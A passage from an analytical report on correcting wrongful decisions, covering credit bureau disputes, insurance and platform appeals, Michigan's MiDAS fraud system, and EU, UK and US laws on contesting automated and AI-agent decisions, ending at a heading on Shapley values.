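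The comparison between Equifax and TransUnion fits the idea that enforcement leads credit bureaus to correct errors. Experian fits it less well, because it faces an active federal lawsuit over its investigations yet reported the least relief of the three. A company contesting a lawsuit may have less reason to change than one that has accepted a binding order and must show that it complies.

Even this explanation is based on very few companies. Equifax's order doesn't mention complaints sent through the CFPB, and the company had about a year to make many of the changes, so it is unclear how much the order affected its 2025 figures. TransUnion's decline began several months after the CFPB stopped most work, and the company attributes it to a new procedure for third-party complaints. Bureaus can also easily change how they categorize closed complaints, so a bureau under pressure might record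 more relief without making many more corrections.

The low rate at which deleted items return to credit reports may be better evidence, because the FTC measured it from the reports themselves. Regulators brought cases over deleted items that reappeared in the mid-1990s, and Congress tightened the rules in 1996. By 2012, only 1% of people whose reports had been corrected saw a deleted item return. Nobody has a comparable figure from before 1996, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

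Private lawsuits don't seem to have filled the gap that the CFPB left. Consumer protection cases in federal courts reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit reporting disputes, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*, but relief rates at Experian and TransUnion fell that year. The lawsuits may change how the bureaus behave, but a case can take years, and someone who needs a mortgage or a flat usually can't wait that long.

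### The case against Experian

The CFPB's lawsuit against Experian could show whether a bureau may lawfully leave an investigation to the furnisher. The agency alleges in its case summary, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, that Experian often just forwards a dispute and applies the furnisher's answer, even when it has evidence that the furnisher is unreliable. Experian denies wrongdoing and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly.

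The CFPB also alleges that deleted accounts return when a new company starts reporting them, because Experian doesn't adequately match the new entry to the old one. One of the two returning items in the FTC's study followed this pattern. A woman got a telecom company's account deleted as not hers, and it came back as a collection item at one bureau, which the FTC didn't identify.

The CFPB filed its case against Experian on 7 January 2025, shortly before the change of administration. It later dismissed six other enforcement actions that included FCRA claims but kept this one, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). The new leadership asked for a pause to review the case, but the judge refused in March 2025, according to Law360's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc*.

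Most of the arguments since then have been about whether the CFPB sued in time. Experian's parent company had signed an agreement extending the deadline for a lawsuit, and Experian, the subsidiary being sued, argued that the agreement didn't bind it. The judge dismissed the complaint in August 2025 but let the CFPB revise it, then rejected Experian's argument in October. Experian filed its answer in November. As of July 2026, the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and no court had decided whether Experian's investigations broke the law.

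### The CFPB's new complaint rules

The CFPB has meanwhile made it harder to complain to the agency. Since 4 February 2026, people have had to click through notices telling them to dispute credit report errors with the credit bureau first. Even people complaining about mortgages or debt collectors see the notices, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*. The CFPB later began requiring both a mobile number and an email address to create an online account.

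The CFPB argues that under the FCRA, people are supposed to start with the credit bureau, and that credit repair companies use the complaint system to avoid this step. That order is reasonable in principle, but the CFPB is also considering letting bureaus return complaints from people who haven't disputed an item directly. About 90% of the people complaining said they had already tried to do so, yet Equifax and TransUnion recently confirmed earlier disputes in only about a third of cases. Unless the bureaus' records improve, such a rule could turn away many people who followed the correct procedure.

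The CFPB has also given companies clearer definitions of each closure category, which should make the bureaus easier to compare but will make it harder to compare 2026 with earlier years. If Experian's relief rate rises, Experian may have corrected more reports or only changed how it records corrections.

The CFPB has also decided to stop publishing consumers' own descriptions of their complaints, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* and ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026). This will leave researchers with less information, because the descriptions let outsiders see what someone believed was wrong and compare it with the category the company chose when it closed the complaint.

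## How well do appeals work outside credit reporting?

US credit law mostly lets people correct data, not reopen the decision based on it. Health insurers, social media platforms and benefits agencies let people challenge the decision itself. People who appeal often win, but most people never appeal, so most mistakes probably go uncorrected.

### Health insurance denials

A US health insurer can refuse to pay for care a patient has already had, or refuse "prior authorisation", meaning approval for care a doctor wants to provide. In either case, the patient can appeal to the insurer, which reviews its own decision. If the insurer upholds the refusal, the patient may be able to take some types of dispute to an independent reviewer.

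KFF, a health policy research organisation, has analysed both kinds of refusal. Its *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for care from doctors and hospitals in the insurer's network, under plans sold on the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans for people on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans.

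| 2024 | Marketplace bills | Medicare Advantage prior authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | About 85 million (19% of claims) | 4.1 million (7.7% of requests) |
| Share of denials appealed | Under 1% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded at least in part | About a third | 80.7% |
| Share of all denials overturned on appeal | About 0.1% | About 9% |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. The marketplace success rate is approximate because KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials, but its published counts (165,863 upheld out of at least 262,982) give 63%.

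Some unappealed marketplace denials did not leave the patient with an unfair bill. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, which a doctor's office can sometimes fix by sending a new claim. Only 5% concerned whether the care was medically necessary. The largest category, at 36%, was "other", so we can't tell from the data how many denials were worth disputing.

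Medicare Advantage patients appealed far more often. One likely reason is that their care was still pending, so they and their doctors had a strong motive to challenge the refusal.

KFF says these appeals may succeed because the insurer was wrong to refuse, or because the doctor later supplied documents missing from the original request. Success rates ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene, which also denied an unusually large share of requests. When an insurer reverses nearly every challenged refusal, either its first decisions are poor or it refuses many requests that a phone call could have completed, and patients wait for care in both cases.

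### Content and accounts under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people a right to challenge an online platform that removes their content or suspends their account. The platform must first send the user a "statement of reasons". According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, the rule the user broke and how to seek redress. It must also disclose whether the platform used automated means.

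Platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database. The eight largest social media platforms submitted about 630 million statements for the second half of 2025, as Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) report in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated, so software already makes and enforces these decisions without a person's approval.

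The database is not a reliable count. TikTok submitted about 169 million statements to it over six months, but TikTok's separate report for the same period listed about 259 million actions under its own rules. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in one source and no fully automated decisions in the other. Trujillo and colleagues advise caution in drawing large conclusions from either source.

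Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can complain to a platform for free about its content moderation decisions. Users had challenged 165 million decisions this way by early 2026, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome, according to Maynard's tally of the platforms' reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*.

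That average hides a wide range:

- YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions that users challenged.
- TikTok reversed 46.2%.
- The online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5%.
- Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints and no outcomes.

YouTube may make fewer mistakes than TikTok, receive weaker complaints or be less willing to admit an error. The reports can't distinguish between these.

A complaint process can also be easy to use but give people little chance to argue their case. The Commission has preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram don't appear to let users add explanations or evidence to an appeal, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. That would leave an innocent user unable to say why the platform is wrong.

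### Independent review that platforms can ignore

Users can also go to an independent out-of-court body. Platforms cover the costs, and users generally pay nothing. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, describes its procedure in its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026). It checks that a dispute falls within its remit, asks the platform for the content and decides whether the platform followed its own policies. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. Decisions took 65 days on average.

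| Outcome at Appeals Centre Europe | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |
| Platform overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of the time counting defaults, but 59% where the centre saw the content. In Maynard's totals, out-of-court bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025, 85.5% of them against the platform. Maynard suggests that only strong cases get that far, or that platforms are too lenient with themselves in internal reviews. Default decisions probably affect this figure too, and may be a simpler explanation for much of it.

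Account suspensions show that winning by default can be worth little to a user. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms gave it the relevant content in fewer than 150. They often said they couldn't find the content, or sent something unhelpful, such as the user's profile description. The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could review. So some of the thousands of people who won by default had probably broken the rules, and those who hadn't have no reasoned decision to show it.

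US credit bureaus must delete an item that they can't verify. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms only have to engage with out-of-court decisions in good faith and can decline to follow them. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report results from User Rights, a German dispute body that employs two of them. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%.

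Withholding evidence is one of several ways institutions can frustrate a challenge. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 challenges to AI systems and found that institutions often denied responsibility, restricted people's ability to object, avoided scrutiny or delayed. The researchers chose well-documented disputes, so their cases can't show how common these tactics are in ordinary complaints.

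### Michigan's automated fraud accusations

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a $52 million computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to detect benefit fraud. Between 2013 and 2015, the agency used it to automatically accuse tens of thousands of people of taking money they weren't owed, according to the news outlet Bridge Michigan. The state later acknowledged that nobody had checked the system's conclusions and that large fines had been imposed automatically.

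In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised claimants' allegations about the MiDAS system. They alleged that it looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, and that it could create a difference by spreading a person's earnings evenly over several months. For example, a man might earn $3,900 in January, lose his job and claim benefits from February. Spreading his pay over the 13 weeks of the quarter gives $300 a week, so he would seem to have hidden wages while claiming.

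The system then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information. It often went to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work. Claimants had ten days to reply, and if they didn't, the system found them guilty of fraud. The notice that followed didn't properly explain the basis for the finding, so even someone who read it in time had few specifics to dispute.

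The agency collected the money by seizing paychecks, tax refunds and other assets, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Someone who had missed the questionnaire and the notice could first learn of the accusation when the agency took money from their pay.

In August 2017 the agency announced that it had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and hadn't appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and agreed to refund $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The agency was reviewing its own decisions, so it had little reason to exaggerate the number of mistakes.

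Claimants had already filed a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in 2015. They argued that the state had taken their property without due process, meaning a fair chance to be heard first. The state fought the case for seven years. In the summer of 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could receive money for the harm, according to Michigan Public (2022). That October the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024.

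About 3,000 people were to share the money (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. Many others whom the system had wrongly accused got nothing from the settlement, because it covered only people whose money the state first took after a cut-off date. The agency's refunds were separate, and for most people they came at least two years after the accusation.

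### Why a high overturn rate has two readings

When four in five appeals succeed, the organisation may be making bad decisions most of the time, or it may be making few mistakes and getting appeals almost entirely from the people harmed by them. Two hypothetical lenders, one of each kind, could have the same statistics. Each uses an AI agent that refuses 10,000 applications. At each lender, 100 people appeal, and a reviewer who never makes mistakes overturns 80 of the refusals.

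| | Careless agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 8,000 | 200 |
| Who appeals | A random 1% of those refused | 80 people with wrong refusals and 20 others |
| Appeals that succeed | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Share of errors corrected | 1% | 40% |
| Errors left uncorrected | 7,920 | 120 |

A regulator who saw only the appeal figures couldn't tell these lenders apart. The share of errors that appeals correct is

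(share of refusals appealed × share of appeals that succeed) ÷ share of refusals that were wrong.

The formula's numerator comes from published figures, but the denominator is usually unknown. For instance, if 5% of marketplace insurance denials were wrong, appeals corrected only about 2% of the mistakes.

Appeals do at least set a minimum for how many mistakes an organisation has made, as Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta. The organisation must have made at least as many as it has admitted on appeal. This holds no matter who chooses to appeal, though the minimum will be far below the true number if only a few unusual people do. In their example, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 out of a million. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of those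 reversals weren't real admissions of error.

This reasoning works only if the second reviewer has the same evidence and applies the same standard as the first. If a doctor sends a missing scan with the appeal, the insurer can approve the treatment without having been wrong to refuse it earlier. If every reversal, even a partial one, corrected an error, at least about 9% of Medicare Advantage denials would have been wrong. Some reversals probably reflect new documents, so the real minimum is lower. For marketplace bills the minimum is about 0.1%, which is too low to be informative.

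The figures are also easy to manipulate. Agarwal and colleagues note that a platform can reduce its reversals by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any wrongful removals. A low overturn rate is therefore weak evidence of good decisions, especially when the organisation reviews its own decisions.

Checking decisions that nobody appealed gives much better evidence. Michigan's review of MiDAS did this, and the agency itself reversed a case for 70% of the people who had not appealed, so the lack of appeals did not mean the decisions were right. The FTC's credit report study had a similar advantage because its researchers recruited people whether or not they had ever disputed anything. Insurers and platforms could check a random sample of unappealed refusals each year at modest cost.

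### What varies between the systems

**Notice.** A platform has to tell users about a restriction and how to challenge it, and its users file tens of millions of complaints every six months. Michigan sent its questions where many people wouldn't see them. Patients usually learn that their insurer has refused to pay, but may not know what they can do about it. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of people with marketplace plans knew that they could appeal to someone outside the insurer, compared with 58% of people on Medicare.

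Even a free appeal takes time, and a patient may need medical records or a doctor's help to make a convincing case. In the same survey, only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance filed a formal appeal. Online complaints take less effort, so people file weak ones too. In the second half of 2025, YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", by Maynard's count. Some limit on abuse is reasonable, but a user who fears a penalty may not risk a second complaint about a real mistake.

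The first appeal usually goes back to the organisation that made the decision. Outside reviewers find mistakes that the organisation missed or wouldn't admit, but few people take their cases that far. Marketplace patients sought external review for only about 4% of the refusals that insurers had upheld. Platform users filed 14,989 out-of-court disputes in six months, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. Moving a case to another office also doesn't ensure that human reviewers examine a computer's decision carefully.

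The original decision normally stays in force during an appeal. Patients go without treatment, and users who rely on a suspended account for work lose income for two months or more. In Michigan, claimants had to recover wages that had already been taken, when they should have been able to contest the decision first. In some card disputes, the bank instead credits the customer while it investigates, which gives it a reason to finish quickly.

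## Which laws already let people challenge decisions made by AI agents?

Data protection law in the EU and the UK already lets people contest some decisions that AI agents make, even if the data behind the decision was accurate. California and Colorado are due to introduce narrower rights on 1 January 2027. In most of the United States, people rejected by an AI agent still have to rely mainly on credit reporting law. A federal court in California is considering whether that law covers AI-made scores.

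These laws were not written with AI agents in mind. Each applies when a decision meets some test, such as being made without human involvement or concerning someone's housing. The refused tenant and the bank customer with the frozen account may therefore have rights in one place and none in another. The laws mostly don't cover the traveller with the wrong ticket, because her agent didn't make a decision about her. Payment law governs her dispute instead.

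### The right to contest under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 applies to a decision about a person if it is "based solely on automated processing" and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it needs to for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

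An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. If it relies on a law that authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but they can be different.

If the tenant lived in the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR would probably protect her. The agent refused her without anyone's approval, and losing a home is probably a significant enough effect to qualify. If the company had no valid ground for automating the refusal, it would have broken the law. If it relied on a contract or consent, she could insist that a person look at her application.

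She could also ask the company under Article 15 what information it holds about her and where it came from, and have it correct any errors under Article 16. Unlike her rights under US credit law, these rights don't depend on a consumer report, so they would apply even if the agent found the eviction through a web search.

But the procedure is slow for someone looking for a flat. The company has a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. The GDPR doesn't require it to hold the flat while it decides, so she may get only a corrected record and, if she can prove a loss, compensation.

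The bank customer's position is weaker. The GDPR's preamble lists fraud monitoring as an example of automated decision-making that a law may authorise, and if his country has such a law, he has only the safeguards that law contains. He must also show that the freeze affected him significantly. A freeze that ends the same afternoon may not be significant enough, even if his rent payment failed, but one that lasts 18 months surely would be.

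### Scores and explanations in the EU's top court

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee send the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her, it told her the score and outlined its method but wouldn't disclose how much each factor counted. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

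The court ruled in December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, people would lack legal protection, because SCHUFA could deny having decided anything and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The ruling may matter a lot for agents that advise people. If the letting company changed its system so that the agent recommended a refusal and a clerk almost always followed it, the tenant could argue that the recommendation was the real decision. But SCHUFA was a separate company selling a score, and how far the same reasoning extends to a recommendation that a company's own agent makes to its staff is not settled. The court also didn't specify how heavily someone must rely on a score before Article 22 applies.

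In February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the court decided what people can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but Dun & Bradstreet, which had done the check, said its logic was a trade secret.

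According to the court, the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. It might do this by telling her how much different data would have changed the result, but not by just giving her a complicated formula. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

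The court tied this right to contestation, reasoning that people can't effectively challenge a decision they don't understand. Freiesleben and colleagues go further and argue that EU law already gives people some rights to three kinds of evidence:

- that the information about them was wrong
- that equally good models disagree about them
- that the decision-maker overlooked information that would have changed the outcome

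The Dun & Bradstreet ruling helps people most when a decision was based on wrong information, because someone who learns which data the company used can check it. The ruling doesn't clearly require a company to build a second model and compare the results.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act lets an affected person ask the deployer what role an AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. It applies even if a human made the final decision using the system's output. It doesn't entitle the person to a review, so they still need the GDPR or another law to get the decision changed.

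Article 86 covers only decisions based on "high-risk" systems in Annex III of the Act. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the list includes systems used in education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. It covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness but not private landlords' screening systems, so the tenant could use the article only if the agent had also judged her creditworthiness. The bank customer almost certainly couldn't use it, because the entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

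The right's start date is also unclear. The EU amended the AI Act in June 2026 and delayed many of its rules on high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. But the right is in Article 86, which is part of Chapter IX. That chapter was due to apply from 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading the right already exists.

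But the rule that makes an Annex III system "high-risk" is in section 1 of Chapter III. A deployer could argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. The deployer's duty to tell people that it is using such a system is also delayed, because it is in section 3. Until the duty applies, many people who might ask for an explanation won't know that they can.

### Couriers and drivers get a faster review

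In the EU, people who find work through apps have the strongest right to review. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, a platform must explain any decision that an automated system made or supported, if the worker asks. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the suspension starts, and if the worker requests a review, it must answer within two weeks. A platform that has infringed the worker's rights must promptly correct the decision or, if it no longer can, pay compensation.

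This right gives a food courier whose app account is suspended most of the protections that a tenant refused a home lacks, including a short deadline and a remedy for a lost opportunity. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Workers in a country that missed that date may struggle to enforce the right, because a directive doesn't usually bind private companies until national law puts it into effect.

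### The UK's safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations no longer need one of the three grounds to automate most decisions that significantly affect people. They need a special justification only if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. They must always provide four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention on request and a way to contest the outcome.

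The safeguards apply when a decision involved no "meaningful human involvement", so having an employee approve every refusal without reading it shouldn't be enough to avoid them. UK courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account, but it doesn't bind them because it came after Brexit.

The tenant would probably have all four safeguards. The bank customer may be better protected in the UK than in an EU country that has authorised automated fraud checks, because the UK safeguards don't depend on which ground the bank relies on. He would still have to show that the freeze was significant, but he could then ask a person at the bank to reconsider without proving that the bank had acted unfairly, which the Kroo customer failed to prove in a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

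He might get very little information, though. UK law lets a bank refuse an access request to the extent that answering it would be likely to hinder efforts to prevent or detect crime. A bank can plausibly say that explaining a fraud flag would teach criminals how to avoid being flagged.

### California and Colorado

The California Privacy Protection Agency finalised rules in 2025 on technology that replaces human decision-making. They apply to significant decisions about housing, jobs, education, healthcare and financial services. From 1 January 2027, a business must tell people before it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision about them, and let them opt out. A business can often refuse the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

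Under these rules, a large letting company that allowed an agent to refuse applicants by itself would have to give the tenant an explanation and either a way to opt out of the agent's decision or an appeal to a human. The rules wouldn't apply if an employee properly reviewed each application and could change the result. California's privacy law also exempts most small businesses and any personal information already covered by federal financial privacy law. The rules therefore probably don't cover the bank customer's account data, even though they mention financial services. Consumer Reports' briefing *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems* criticises the rules for covering far fewer uses than the law Colorado passed in 2024.

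That Colorado law never took effect. The state's governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It can therefore apply even when a human makes the final decision. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists decisions about housing, jobs, insurance and financial services among those covered.

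Under Colorado's law, someone who gets an adverse result must receive a description of the tool's role within 30 days, CFO Dive reports. People can also correct their data and get meaningful human review, and deployers must keep records for three years, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. Of the US laws, this one fits the tenant's case best. She could learn that an agent had influenced the refusal, have the eviction removed and ask a person to decide again. The three-year rule would also stop the letting company from deleting its records before she complained.

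The bank customer can be less confident, because a temporary freeze may not count as denying someone a financial service. Colorado's 2024 law also exempted most anti-fraud technology, and the AI Act exempts fraud detection. Legislators seem wary of letting people challenge fraud checks, perhaps because fraudsters could do so too.

Other states require little more than notice. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants and employees when AI is used in decisions such as hiring and firing, according to *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The state's regulator proposed rules on what the notice should contain, then withdrew them in June. An applicant can learn that AI was involved but gets no new way to have the decision reviewed.

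### Could federal law override the states?

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's original law, arguing among other things that it violated free speech. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. A judge suspended enforcement that month. The state has since replaced the law, but the case remains open. Colorado took comments on draft rules for the new law until 26 October. Epstein Becker Green reports that xAI will have 28 days after the state adopts final rules to ask the court to block them. The law could therefore take effect on 1 January and be halted soon afterwards.

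In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider excessive. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and by early September 2026 the task force created to bring these challenges had not started a case of its own. Congress could override state laws, but the most detailed proposal, a draft that two House members released in June 2026, would mainly stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how companies use them, for example in hiring. If Congress passed the draft unchanged, the rights in California and Colorado would probably survive.

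### Is an AI-made score a consumer report?

If the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers AI-made scores, people throughout the United States already have a right to dispute the information behind those scores. Two job applicants are testing whether it does in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a proposed class action filed in January 2026. Eightfold sells large employers software that scores each applicant from 0 to 5 on how likely they are to succeed in a job.

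The applicants allege that Eightfold secretly gathers information from social media, location data and online activity. They say it has collected data on more than a billion workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*. If so, they argue, Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and its score is a consumer report. Employers would then have to show applicants the report before rejecting them because of it, and Eightfold would have to investigate disputes. The applicants don't need to prove that the scores are biased or even wrong.

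Eightfold denies gathering information in this way. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) reports that, in a July 2026 brief, the company described itself as a software company that doesn't compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports. In this view, the employer is only using a tool to assess its own applicants, as it might use a spreadsheet. Polenberg's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) takes a similar view and argues that legislators, not judges, should decide whether to regulate such tools.

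Both sides can find support in the FCRA's definition of a reporting agency, which is a business that regularly "assembles or evaluates" information about consumers in order to supply reports to others. Scoring applicants looks like evaluating them. But if the information comes from the employer and the score goes back only to that employer, Eightfold is less clearly supplying a report to anyone else. The applicants' case is much stronger if they can prove that Eightfold adds information from other sources.

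Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard Eightfold's request to dismiss the case on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled by early September, and the request still appeared to be undecided in Jordan Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (1 October 2026). Letting the case continue wouldn't establish that the scores are consumer reports, because the judge has to assume at this stage that the applicants' factual claims are true, and the main dispute is about what data Eightfold uses.

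A win for the applicants could help the tenant if her letting company bought its screening agent from a firm that collects outside information. That firm would have to investigate the eviction record, and the letting company would have to send her a notice. A win would help much less with the score, because an applicant who scores 2 out of 5 on accurate facts may have nothing to correct.

Discrimination law also lets people challenge hiring software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants claim that Workday's screening tools disadvantage people because of race, age or disability. In June 2026, a federal judge let most of their claims proceed. Such a lawsuit can change how a tool treats thousands of people, but it does little for someone whom an agent mistook for someone else, unless such mistakes disproportionately affect a protected group.

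### The Rite Aid order

The US has one notable precedent for giving rights to people whom a machine flags as suspicious. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. The system alerted employees when a customer appeared to match a face in its database. The FTC alleged that it produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers around, told them to leave or called the police, and in one case they searched an 11-year-old girl. Employees acted on the alerts, so the system wasn't fully an agent, but the people it flagged were in much the same position as the bank customer.

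In December 2023 the FTC used its general power to stop unfair business practices to reach a settlement with Rite Aid that banned the company from using facial recognition for security for five years. The FTC can use that power even if no law specifically covers AI, no consumer report was involved and the decision wasn't fully automated. If Rite Aid used any other automated biometric security system, or returned to facial recognition after the ban, it would have to tell people when it added them to a database and when it acted against them because of a match. It would also have to investigate complaints and answer them in writing.

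The order therefore guarantees flagged people notice and an answer, which most of the laws above don't. But it binds only Rite Aid, and only the FTC can enforce it. Nobody is likely to find out how well the complaint procedure works, because Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, while the ban was still running. The order is mainly useful as a model for other settlements. The FTC could demand similar terms from a bank's software supplier or a shop that uses agents to identify suspects, but the people those companies flag can't demand them themselves.

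### What each trigger misses

A deployer can fall outside these laws without trying to. For example, an agent might keep asking an applicant for more documents and never issue a refusal. If the applicant gives up, there is no single significant decision to contest.

| Trigger | Where it applies | Agent behaviour that can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| "Solely automated" | GDPR and UK law | The agent recommends a refusal, and an employee weighs it properly before deciding |
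| Legal or similarly significant effect | GDPR and UK law | The agent imposes many small delays or requests, none of them serious by itself |
| "High-risk" system | AI Act, Article 86 | The agent freezes an account for suspected fraud, or screens a tenant without judging her creditworthiness |
| Replaces human decision-making | California | The agent chooses what a human reviewer reads, and the reviewer makes the decision |
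| "Consequential decision" | Colorado | The agent refuses a shopper's refund, which isn't among the areas the law covers |
| "Consumer report" | FCRA | The landlord's own agent searches the web, so no reporting agency supplies anything |
| Platform work | Platform Work Directive | The agent suspends a customer's account instead of a courier's |

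## What kind of explanation helps a person prove a decision wrong?

Several of these laws entitle people to an explanation, but even an accurate explanation may not be enough to prove a decision wrong. A person with a false record needs to see the information the decision-maker used. Most explanation methods instead describe how a model turns that information into a result, or what the person could change to get a better result.

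Suppose the letting company's agent scores each applicant and refuses anyone with fewer than 60 points. Everyone starts with 70. The agent subtracts 15 for each eviction on file and 8 for each debt in arrears, then adds 3 for each year in the applicant's current job, up to five years. The tenant's file lists one eviction, two debts in arrears and four years in her job:

70 − 15 − 16 + 12 = 51

The agent refuses her. The debts are hers, but the eviction belongs to someone else. Without it, she would have scored 66 and passed.

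### Reason codes

A reason code is a short standard statement of a factor that lowered a person's score. US credit law doesn't require landlords to give reasons, but suppose the letting company follows the rules for lenders. The CFPB's commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons and allows others that give similar results. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. The reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below that average.

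With invented averages, the calculation looks like this:

| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evictions | −15 | −1.5 | 13.5 | −9 | 6 |
| Debts in arrears | −16 | −4 | 12 | −4 | 12 |
| Years in job | +12 | +9 | None | +4.2 | None |

The eviction is the main reason if the company compares her with all applicants, but the debts are the main reason if it compares her with those who barely passed. Both answers are legitimate, so the order of the reasons depends partly on the company's choice of comparison group, which she never sees.

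"Eviction on file" would alert the tenant at once, because nobody has ever evicted her. But lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted, so the company might write only "rental history", which she could easily take to mean she hadn't rented for long enough. Even "eviction on file" wouldn't identify the court record or the company that supplied it. And if the file had instead listed two debts when she had only one, "debts in arrears" would have looked correct to her.

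Congress expected the reasons given for a credit denial to help applicants in ways other than proving the decision wrong. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, which gives short residence, a recent job change and over-extended finances as examples of what applicants would benefit from knowing. An applicant who learns that such a fact counted against them can wait or pay off some debt, but has no error to correct.

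### Shapley values and LIME

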